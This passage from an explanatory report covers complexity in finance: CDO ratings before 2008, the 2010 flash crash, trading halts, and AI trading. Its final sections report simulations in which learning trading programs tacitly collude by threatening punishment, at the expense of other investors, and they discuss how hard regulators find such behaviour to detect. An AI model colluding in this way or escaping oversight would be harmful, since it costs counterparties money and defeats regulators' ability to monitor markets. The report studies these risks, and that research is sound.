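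By Brunnermeier's definition, anyone who rated that middle tranche AAA did not understand whether it was safe, because a small correction to one input would change the answer. The inputs for American mortgages were poor because subprime lending, which goes to borrowers with weak credit, had grown from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, leaving little history for estimating defaults. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported that CDO managers bought lower-rated tranches of mortgage securities and pooled them in the hope of diversifying. Those securities were already tranches, so a CDO made from them was in effect a CDO-squared.

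### The reading an investor would have had to do

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, estimated how much a careful investor would have had to read in an April 2009 speech, *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009). He assumed a prospectus of 200 pages for a mortgage security and 300 for a CDO. A CDO of mortgage securities typically held 150 of them, so its investor would have had to read 30,300 pages. For a CDO-squared, which held 125 of these CDOs, he gave a figure of more than a billion pages.

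The figure of a billion pages, which people still quote, comes from an arithmetic error. Haldane's formula multiplies the pages in the CDO prospectuses by the pages in the mortgage prospectuses, when it should add them. With his inputs, the correct total is 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million pages. Reading that many at 300 pages a day would take nearly 35 years, so his point still holds.

Haldane's figures also imply up to 94 million mortgages behind one CDO-squared if none of the pools overlapped, but the United States had only about 50 million mortgaged homes. Overlap would have meant less for the investor to read, but it would also have made the pools more likely to fail together, a risk the ratings needed to account for.

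Any investor could get much of this material by asking for it. The prospectuses were hard to understand rather than secret, although lenders did also hide things, such as borrowers' false statements about their income.

### Hiding bad loans in full view

A computer could perhaps have read the 3.8 million pages. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) asked whether a seller could cheat even a buyer who had the right model of defaults, knew what was in every CDO and owned the fastest computers available. Brunnermeier wrote the paper with three computer scientists.

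A bank that sells a CDO knows more about the underlying loans than the buyer does. Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, for a single CDO, the bank can remove almost all of the cost of this private knowledge by keeping the junior tranche, which takes the first losses. Arora and colleagues considered a bank that sells many CDOs at once. The bank sorts its loans into classes, for example by region and credit score, and it alone knows that some classes are worthless. It has to include all the loans in the sale, but it chooses which CDO each one goes into.

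In their basic model, even good loans default half the time. A CDO of 100 good loans might pay in full if no more than 60 default and nothing otherwise. On average 50 will default, with a standard deviation of 5, so the CDO fails roughly 2 percent of the time. If the bank replaces 20 of the good loans with worthless ones, the average rises to 60 and the CDO fails nearly half the time. If the bank had instead spread its bad loans evenly across all its CDOs, the safety margin would have absorbed most of the damage.

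Buyers can see which classes each CDO draws on, but they don't know which classes are bad. To detect rigged CDOs, they have to look for a group of classes that appears too often in some group of CDOs. With 1,000 classes, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose a group of 50, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this search the planted dense subgraph problem, and some have proposed encryption methods that rely on its difficulty.

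The result depends on several assumptions:

- No fast method exists for solving the problem at the relevant sizes. This is a conjecture, and a more specialised one than the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP.
- The bank sells a large number of CDOs, and only the bank knows which classes are bad.
- The buyer has limited computing time. A buyer with unlimited time could check every combination and would not be fooled.

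The damage also depends on the product's design. With all-or-nothing CDOs like the one above, the trap can cost buyers more than the bad loans do. This cannot happen with ordinary tranches, because each default reduces the payout by at most the value of one loan. Arora and colleagues also found CDO designs that resist this kind of tampering, at least in their simple setting.

There is no evidence that a bank ever hid loans this way. Such evidence would be hard to find, because firms did not publish their derivative trades, and in some versions of the model buyers could not prove the tampering even after losing their money. The best-known allegation of the period involved a simpler kind of concealment, described in Arora and colleagues' 2011 article on the same result. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Goldman Sachs of not telling buyers of a CDO called Abacus that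 a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its mortgages. Two banks lost almost $1 billion on Abacus within months. Goldman later paid $550 million to settle.

The theorem therefore explains little about 2008, but it shows a limit of disclosure. Even if regulators forced a seller to publish everything except its private opinion of the loans, buyers might still be unable to tell an honest portfolio from a rigged one.

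### Trusting the rating agencies

Most investors never tried to assess the securities. They relied on Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch, which had graded corporate bonds for decades. Rules also allowed many pension funds and insurers to buy only highly rated debt. By mid-2007, 37,000 American structured securities had the top rating, AAA. According to figures that Coval and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

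In Hardwig's terms this was a chain of trust, and it could have been a reasonable one. The investor wanted a safe return and believed that an expert had the evidence. But the results were hard to judge. A pension saver can compare her fund with an index every year. A AAA tranche that fails only when house prices fall nationwide will pay on time every month while they rise, just as a truly safe bond will, so even ten good years could not show an investor which of the two she owned.

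A rating also does not show in what economic conditions a default is likely. An ordinary company may fail in good times or bad, because of a bad product or a dishonest manager. Pooling averages out this kind of bad luck but leaves the risk of a downturn in the whole economy. Coval and colleagues compared senior tranches to catastrophe insurance, with a recession as the catastrophe. They argued that investors should have demanded a much higher return for holding these tranches than for holding a company's bond with the same rating.

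The rating errors then appeared all at once. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14 percent of those that had started at AAA. The agencies cut to junk 27 of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year. According to the FCIC's final report, Moody's rated about 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83 percent of them.

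Investors could in principle reverse the decision by selling, but by then hardly anyone was buying. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

Redress came years after the crisis, and most of it did not go to the investors who had bought the securities. S&P paid the federal government and the states $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's paid them $864 million in 2017, to settle claims that they had inflated their ratings. S&P had argued that its ratings were opinions protected as free speech under the US Constitution.

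### Whether people failed to understand or had no reason to

Coval and colleagues blame a misunderstanding shared by rating agencies, investors and regulators, none of whom seemed to recognise that pooling and ranking the claims would magnify errors too small to matter for a single bond. In May 2008 Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

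But one conversation suggests that people could have understood the problem. In March 2007 an analyst at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what its subprime ratings depended on. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and house prices that kept rising by a few percent a year. The analyst asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period. The staff replied that the models would break down completely, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. The analyst needed no advanced mathematics to find this out. People had the concepts they needed but very few of them asked, so the case falls well short of what this report calls loss of comprehension.

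The second explanation is that they had little reason to ask. The bank that issued a security paid for its rating, and Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from structured products. SEC investigators found a message in which an agency analyst said a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Banks also had a reason to want the ratings, which Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, connects to the Recourse Rule that American regulators adopted in 2001. It required banks to hold $4 of capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) for every $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. Miller estimates that by early 2009 it would have cost up to $66 billion to make the large banks that had commented on drafts of the rule solvent again.

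Many insiders kept their mortgage securities and lost money, which suggests that bad incentives do not fully explain the crisis. The economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen made this argument in a 2012 paper, which the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion discussed in *Mistakes were made*. They considered a rule adopted after the crisis that makes lenders keep 5 percent of the risk on certain mortgages. Applied to the $791 billion of subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007, such a rule would have left lenders with about $40 billion of exposure. Investment banks already held hundreds of billions of dollars of these assets when the market collapsed.

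Foote and his colleagues also showed that some insiders understood the securities quite well. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers calculated that subprime pools would lose about 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. They called this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5 percent chance. On this account, the banks knew what a fall in prices would do but misjudged how likely it was, and a better understanding of tranches would not have corrected that mistake. The Lehman figures cover only the mortgage pools, though, and it is less clear that many people had traced the losses through a CDO-squared.

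A third explanation is leverage, or how much the banks had borrowed. At the end of 2007 Lehman had about $31 of assets for every $1 of shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 percent in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders' money. Investors in technology shares lost more after 2000 than anyone in 2007 expected investors to lose on subprime mortgages, but few had bought with borrowed money, and no banking crisis followed.

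Leverage explains why the losses were so dangerous, but Haldane argued in his speech that incomprehension also contributed to the panic. When Lehman failed in September 2008, sellers of insurance against its default had to pay out only about $5 billion net. Markets still froze, because a bank could not tell which of its trading partners might be in trouble. That depended on the partners' own partners, and so on down the chain. Haldane thought this left the bank worse off than a lottery player, who at least knows the odds.

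Incentives probably did more than complexity to create the bad securities, since a few pointed questions could expose their weakest assumption but hardly anyone was paid to ask them. Complexity did make the crisis harder to stop.

### The case for simple rules

If bankers and regulators can't measure the risks accurately, one response is to stop relying on the measurement. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) begins with a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. Haldane and his colleague Vasileios Madouros thought that bank regulation had instead become more complicated. The first international agreement on bank capital, reached in Basel in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616.

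The dispute is mainly about two ways of measuring whether a bank has enough capital. The leverage ratio divides its capital by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its supposed risk. Suppose a bank has $40 of capital and $1,000 of AAA mortgage securities with a weight of 20 percent. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent. Its risk-weighted ratio is $40 divided by $200, or 20 percent, which looks very safe, but a 4 percent loss on the securities would wipe out the bank's capital.

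Haldane and Madouros compared the two measures for about 100 large banks around the world, using figures from before the crisis. The leverage ratio helped to distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio, which takes far more information to calculate, did not. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman and colleagues, 2021) also found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex ones. Its simulations suggested that simple methods are more likely to perform better when data are scarce and extreme events are relatively common, as is the case with banking crises.

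The evidence is more mixed outside that crisis. Arturo Estrella and colleagues studied American bank failures between 1989 and 1993 and found that the two kinds of ratio predicted failure about equally well up to two years ahead, while the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. A measure may also predict failure less well once regulators make it a target, because more banks will then manage their business around it.

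Supporters of simple rules and supporters of complex ones disagree about which are easier to game. Kwak (2012), writing about Haldane's paper, summarised the argument that simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game. Supporters of complex rules reply that the world is complicated. They can also point out that a leverage ratio counts a Treasury bond and a subprime loan the same, so a bank at its limit can raise its expected profit by selling the bond and making the loan. Banks can also disguise their total assets. In mid-2008 Lehman used an accounting device called Repo 105 to remove about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet at the end of the quarter, which made it look less indebted.

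But the Recourse Rule shows that banks can game risk weights too, and with less chance that outsiders will notice. A journalist can check a leverage ratio from a published balance sheet, while checking a risk-weighted ratio means checking the weights. This is a good reason to use both, with the leverage ratio as a minimum that applies however safe a bank's assets appear to be, as the 2010 Basel agreement provides. (In 2026 Brunnermeier would call for similarly blunt rules for AI in finance.)

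### Bank capital rules in 2026

American regulators have loosened the simple rule and are about to loosen the complex one. In November 2025 they relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks, arguing that it had discouraged those banks from holding and trading Treasury bonds. In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies replaced a stricter 2023 proposal on risk-weighted capital with new proposals, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains. The 2023 proposal might have raised capital requirements by 20 percent, while the new ones would cut them by about 5 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi's *Fed Relaxes Capital Rules for Large Banks* (2026).

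Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that finishing the rules would help banks plan (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The Fed's board will vote on the rules on 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

The Fed also sets capital requirements through stress tests, in which it estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes meant to make the tests more transparent and their results less volatile. It will average each bank's results over two years and publish its models annually. For years the Fed had kept important details secret, partly so that banks could not tailor their assets to the test. Publishing the models lets outside analysts look for mistakes like Fitch's assumption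 about house prices, but it could also help banks find assets whose risks the Fed has underestimated.

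## The flash crash of 2010: a market too fast to follow

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about twenty minutes. Investors in mortgage securities had years to ask questions about them, but nobody had time during the crash to find out why share prices were moving. An automatic rule paused trading in one market for five seconds, and prices there then began to rise. Regulators published their explanation almost five months later.

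### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, reconstructed the afternoon in joint findings included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Share prices had been falling all day, partly because investors worried about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy had become scarce for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

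At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the seller, but according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Each minute, the seller's program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. If the market had just traded 10,000 contracts, the program would try to sell 900 in the next minute. If volume tripled, it would try to sell 2,700. This rule is sensible as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

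The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By about 2:41 they had bought some 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell the excess. With few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The futures fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Regulators called this a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW. By then, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's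 level.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped matching E-mini orders for five seconds, under a rule the exchange had designed for stop-loss orders. These are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The system pauses trading if it calculates that waiting stop-loss orders would drive the price outside a set range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade, according to IFM, an educational body for the futures industry. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, while the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

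The rule used only prices and waiting orders, so nobody at the exchange had to work out what was wrong. It would have worked the same way if the seller had been a fraudster or a faulty program. Its designers did have to recognise in advance that a price can fall for lack of buyers even when there is no bad news. In Brunnermeier's terms, they understood the market well enough to say when trading should pause, but not what had gone wrong on a particular afternoon.

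It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress five days later that the futures stopped falling at the moment of the pause, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. That comparison is good evidence, but CME had an interest in making it. Prices may have dropped far enough to attract buyers even without the pause.

### Shares for a penny

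The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., according to the SEC chairman's testimony to Congress. That left it 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. The stock market had a rule for halting all trading, but it required a 10 percent fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have triggered it.

Many firms that normally stand ready to trade shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. So many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders then reached stub quotes, which are prices so far from the market that the firms posting them never expected anyone to accept them. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had cost about $40, traded for one cent. Some buy orders also reached stub quotes, and a few shares of the auction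 house Sotheby's sold for almost $100,000 each. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00 p.m.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from the share's price at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 did not. Redress came much faster than it had for mortgage investors, but the cut-off was arbitrary and nobody had announced it beforehand.

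### Five years of explanations

When the two regulators published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) on 18 May, they were still collecting data. Their final findings, on 30 September, emphasised the fund's sale in a nervous market. The fund took about 20 minutes to sell its contracts on 6 May. It had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, using methods that took account of price and time. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit", but he too said the fund's sale put the markets into shock.

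CME disputed the regulators' account, saying that the fund's orders made up less than 9 percent of trading while its program ran, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts after prices had started to recover. Both figures are compatible with that account. The program had already sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. And because high-frequency traders were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves, a modest share of total trading could be a large share of the selling that needed buyers who would hold the contracts.

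*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The paper compared every E-mini transaction that day with those of the previous three days. The 16 accounts it classified as high-frequency traders handled almost a third of the day's volume but rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without trading in a completely different way. This clears them of starting the crash, but it also suggests that a market can break down while its fastest traders behave as usual.

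In April 2015, American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which the regulators had not mentioned in 2010. Spoofing means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. Sarao's program placed large orders to sell E-minis slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. Prosecutors said that on 6 May 2010 these orders at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell, and that they contributed to the crash.

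Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, so no trial tested how much his orders had mattered. He had switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The economist Eric Aldrich and two colleagues concluded in 2017 that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and their simulation produced a similar crash using only the fund's sale and the market conditions. It seems more likely that he made a fragile market slightly worse. Even so, investigators with months to work and access to private records had left out someone whom prosecutors later considered important.

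### The Treasury market in October 2014

The market for US government bonds had a similar episode on 15 October 2014, which remains harder to explain. At 9:33 a.m. the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond began to fall sharply as its price rose. By 9:45 the yield had returned to roughly where it started. In the presentation *Joint Staff Report*, Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, officials who worked on the investigation, noted the "apparent absence of news". The yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. Larger swings had occurred on only three days since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement.

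Nine months later, the *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC described several contributing conditions, including record trading and a shortage of standing offers, but found no single cause. The investigators had confidential data from both the bond and futures markets, but even a record of every trade, showing who bought and sold in which second, may not explain why they all did so at once.

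Treasury prices reversed without a trading halt, which weakens the case that the five-second pause caused the E-mini's recovery. But traders in both markets had a reasonable idea of what they were buying. Someone who saw a Treasury bond's price rise sharply in six minutes, with no news, could guess that the old price was closer to the right one.

### A record of every order

The slow investigation of the 2010 crash persuaded the SEC that it needed better data. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders for American shares and options. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026) reports that the annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. The database also drew complaints about privacy. A securities industry group called it a "honeypot" for hackers, and in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped collecting information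 that identifies individual investors, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026).

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. Firms would still report much the same data. Most would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two such clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast program to react many times. Investigators might therefore be unable to tell which of two firms acted first.

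The database also leaves out futures, where the 2010 crash began. It records what traders did but not what they intended, which would make it hard to prove, for instance, that trading programs had learned to collude without anyone telling them to.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Other reforms tried to limit the damage from a crash, whatever its cause. The SEC banned stub quotes in late 2010. Since 2013, price bands have kept most large companies' shares from trading more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and at certain times of day. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

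Halts for the whole stock market are older. Exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day, and used them only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and again if it falls 13 percent before then. If it falls 20 percent, the market closes for the day. People's Pundit Daily (2020) published these thresholds on 12 March 2020, the second of four days that month when the market fell 7 percent and trading stopped as the pandemic spread.

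### Whether halts cause panic

A trading halt could make a crash worse if traders rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold that triggers the halt seems to pull prices towards it. MIT Sloan described a model in which this happens even though every investor is rational. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares know they won't be able to sell during the halt, so they reduce their holdings as prices approach the threshold. Their sales make the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell too.

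In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both thresholds twice within four trading days, and the second time it fell from 5 to 7 percent within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule on 8 January. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably contributed to the falls, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second.

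The American evidence from March 2020 is more encouraging:

- WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Selling pressure eased afterwards. Its members run the halts, so it is not a neutral judge.
- *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.
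- The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices did seem to fall faster as they neared the threshold. It also cited the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market then stayed close to the 7 percent level for most of the session.

Well-spaced thresholds for halting trading seem to do more good than harm. But the four halts in ten days in March 2020 are a small sample, and no one can observe how those days would have gone without them. Traders also knew why prices were falling, so those halts do not show how well a pause works when traders don't know the cause.

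### When trading resumes

A halt only postpones trading, and someone has to be willing to buy when it ends. On 24 August 2015, price bands meant to prevent trades at absurd prices caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that hold many assets but trade like a single share). Traders usually value such a fund by adding up the prices of what it holds. That morning many of those prices were missing or out of date, partly because of the halts, so traders were reluctant to buy the funds, and some fell more than 20 percent below the value of their holdings. Some funds were halted again as their prices recovered, because the bands also limit rapid rises.

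Hong Kong tried a much longer pause in 1987. Its stock exchange closed for four days after the worldwide crash, and when it reopened, share prices fell by a third in one day.

People can design a trading halt without knowing what will cause the next crash, but the buyers who end that crash need some independent idea of what the asset is worth. Accenture's buyers had one because it was plainly the same company at 2:50 as at 2:40. If AI systems designed assets that only they could value, a pause would give human buyers more time but no better reason to buy. Investors in subprime mortgage securities had months to think after the market seized up in 2007, and most still did not want to buy. Some economists also doubt that an off switch for AI trading would work at all.

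## AI traders and central banks: the Jackson Hole debate of 2026

The programs in the 2010 flash crash followed rules that people had written, so investigators could eventually identify those rules. Newer trading programs learn their own rules by trial and error. In August 2026 Brunnermeier warned central bankers at the Jackson Hole symposium that AI traders might come to understand markets, and central banks, better than people do. One of his slides quoted Harari's forecast that within a decade nobody would understand finance.

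Brunnermeier presented this as a downside scenario, and he thought AI's benefits for finance would probably outweigh its risks. Nobody has yet observed a market like the one he describes, but his argument draws on simulations in which simple trading programs learned to collude.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Traders collude when they compete less with one another so that they all make more money. People usually have to talk to each other to do this, and regulators enforcing competition law mostly look for evidence that they did. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could collude without communicating or being told to cooperate.

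In each round of the simulated market, a new asset goes on sale and pays out at the end. Two programs receive the payout amount in advance. A group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, and sets the price using a record of past rounds.

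Each program uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face, defined by the last round's price and payout and the current payout. The columns are 15 possible order sizes. Each of the 46,500 cells holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from placing that order in that situation. A dollar earned in the next round counts as 95 cents today. After each round the program updates one cell:

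new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

Suppose the old estimate is 300, the program earns 20, and the highest estimate for its new situation is 320. The term in brackets is 20 + 304 = 324, so the estimate rises to 300.24. At first the program often picks orders at random to see what happens, but it does this less and less. Otherwise it picks the order with the highest estimate. Nothing in the table represents the other program.

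Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. When there was little random trading, the programs' final profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the level of a perfect cartel, which was only about 10 percent more than they would have earned by competing. The investors who ignored the news bore almost all of the cost.

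### Why a threat of punishment sustains collusion

The programs can earn more by holding back. Suppose that in a single round of trading, both know an asset is worth $12 more than everyone else expects, and each unit they buy raises its price by $1. If they compete, each does best to buy 4 units. The price rises by $8, so each makes $4 a unit, or $16. If each buys only 3, the price rises by $6, so each makes $6 a unit, or $18.

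| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| A breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

A would gain $2.25 by breaking ranks if nothing happened afterwards. But if a breach leads both programs to compete for the next two rounds, A earns $16 instead of $18 in each. Those losses are worth about $1.90 and $1.80 today, for a total of $3.70, so the breach doesn't pay. One round of punishment would not be enough to deter it. Two rounds would not be enough either if B noticed only half of A's breaches, because the expected cost would fall to $1.85.

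Trader B doesn't see trader A's orders and can only detect that the price moved further than usual for an asset of that value, so this kind of collusion requires prices that reveal what other traders did.

Dou and colleagues found this pattern in the trained programs. When they forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round, both traded heavily in the next round and earned less than usual, then gradually returned to restrained trading. When the researchers disturbed the price directly, a tiny disturbance had no effect on average, while larger ones all set off a similar response, even though their sizes differed considerably. When they hid the previous round's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

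Economists call this "punishment," but the programs learn only that heavy orders have the highest estimate after a large price move. They learn this in stages. Heavy orders do best against an opponent that is still trading at random, so both programs begin by competing hard. This competition lowers their profits, and the estimates for heavy orders slowly fall. Eventually, light orders have the higher estimate after moderate price moves. Both programs then place light orders after such moves, which produces another moderate move, so the restraint continues.

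### A shared mistake that pays

When there is a lot of random trading, prices carry too little information for punishment to work. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, because both had learned the same mistake.

Suppose a program makes a large purchase just as the noise traders happen to buy too. The price shoots up and the program loses heavily. It lowers its estimate of the profit from large purchases and stops making them, so the estimate is never corrected. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high, but it then repeats the order and later results correct the estimate. Because only the underestimates last, both programs become too cautious, and they earn more because both hold back.

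When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily in this noisy market, it made money at the other's expense. The other program did not react, but the first still went back to small orders in the next round. Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through error "artificial stupidity". They warn that a regulator who limited the programs' memory might prevent the first kind but make the second worse. Adding more competing programs, up to nine, generally reduced both kinds.

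Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair, especially for the shared mistake, where no threat stops either program from competing. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. The traders earn more than competitors would, and each could gain for a while at the others' expense by abandoning the shared strategy. The definition matters in court because American antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same money under either definition.

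It is much less clear how often this would happen in a real market, with many firms and more sophisticated programs. Billions of practice rounds are more realistic than they sound, since hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* also cites 2026 work in which a more modern learning method reached above-competitive prices after much shorter training, though in markets for goods. The closest evidence outside simulations comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

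### Language models coordinate less

Many newer AI agents rely on large language models, which reason from instructions and from what they learned in training instead of filling in a table of profits. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of program as investors in a mutual fund. Each investor chose whether to withdraw its money. A strong fund would survive even if everyone left. A moderately strong fund would survive if most investors stayed and fail if they all left.

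The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong enough that leaving made no sense. Withdrawing brought a small but certain payment, while staying sometimes brought nothing. Each time staying brought nothing during training, the program lowered its estimate of the payoff from staying, much as the trading programs learned to avoid large orders after a bad loss. The researchers compare this to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then would not sit on a cold one either.

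Investors that used language models never left a strong fund. They were unpredictable when the fund was in middling health, because identical models with identical instructions disagreed about what the others would do. Economic theory gives no single answer in that case, since each investor should do what the others do. Giving each model slightly different private information about the fund made their beliefs more similar, because it gave them something to base a choice on.

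Anand and colleagues stress that the run on the fund differs from collusion, because the Q-learning investors coordinated on an outcome that hurt them all. They studied withdrawals, not trading, so their results can't show that traders using language models would compete honestly. But the results do suggest that a regulator who knows only that "AI" is managing the money can't tell whether to prepare for a run or for confusion.

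### How asymmetric understanding differs from asymmetric information

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is failing. The buyer doesn't know this, but she knows what a gearbox is, so she can ask about it, hire a mechanic or insist on a warranty. Much of finance relies on auditors and rating agencies the way she relies on the mechanic.

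Brunnermeier argues that these remedies fail when the two sides do not share the same concepts. He calls understanding asymmetric when one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically misleading. Opacity alone does not create this asymmetry, because the opaque party must also be able to predict the other. A program that behaves erratically cannot do this, and neither can two AI traders that are opaque to each other.

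He gives two reasons to expect AI to have the advantage. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by institutions that have to explain their decisions, and programs that learn by playing against themselves can find strategies no human has shown them. He accepts that people still know local, unwritten things that are not in any training data.

The colluding programs in the simulation don't meet his definition. They contained no model of human traders, and the researchers worked out what they were doing by hiding information from them and seeing how their behavior changed. A regulator could do the same with a copy of a firm's program, but not with a live market in which hundreds of programs respond to one another.

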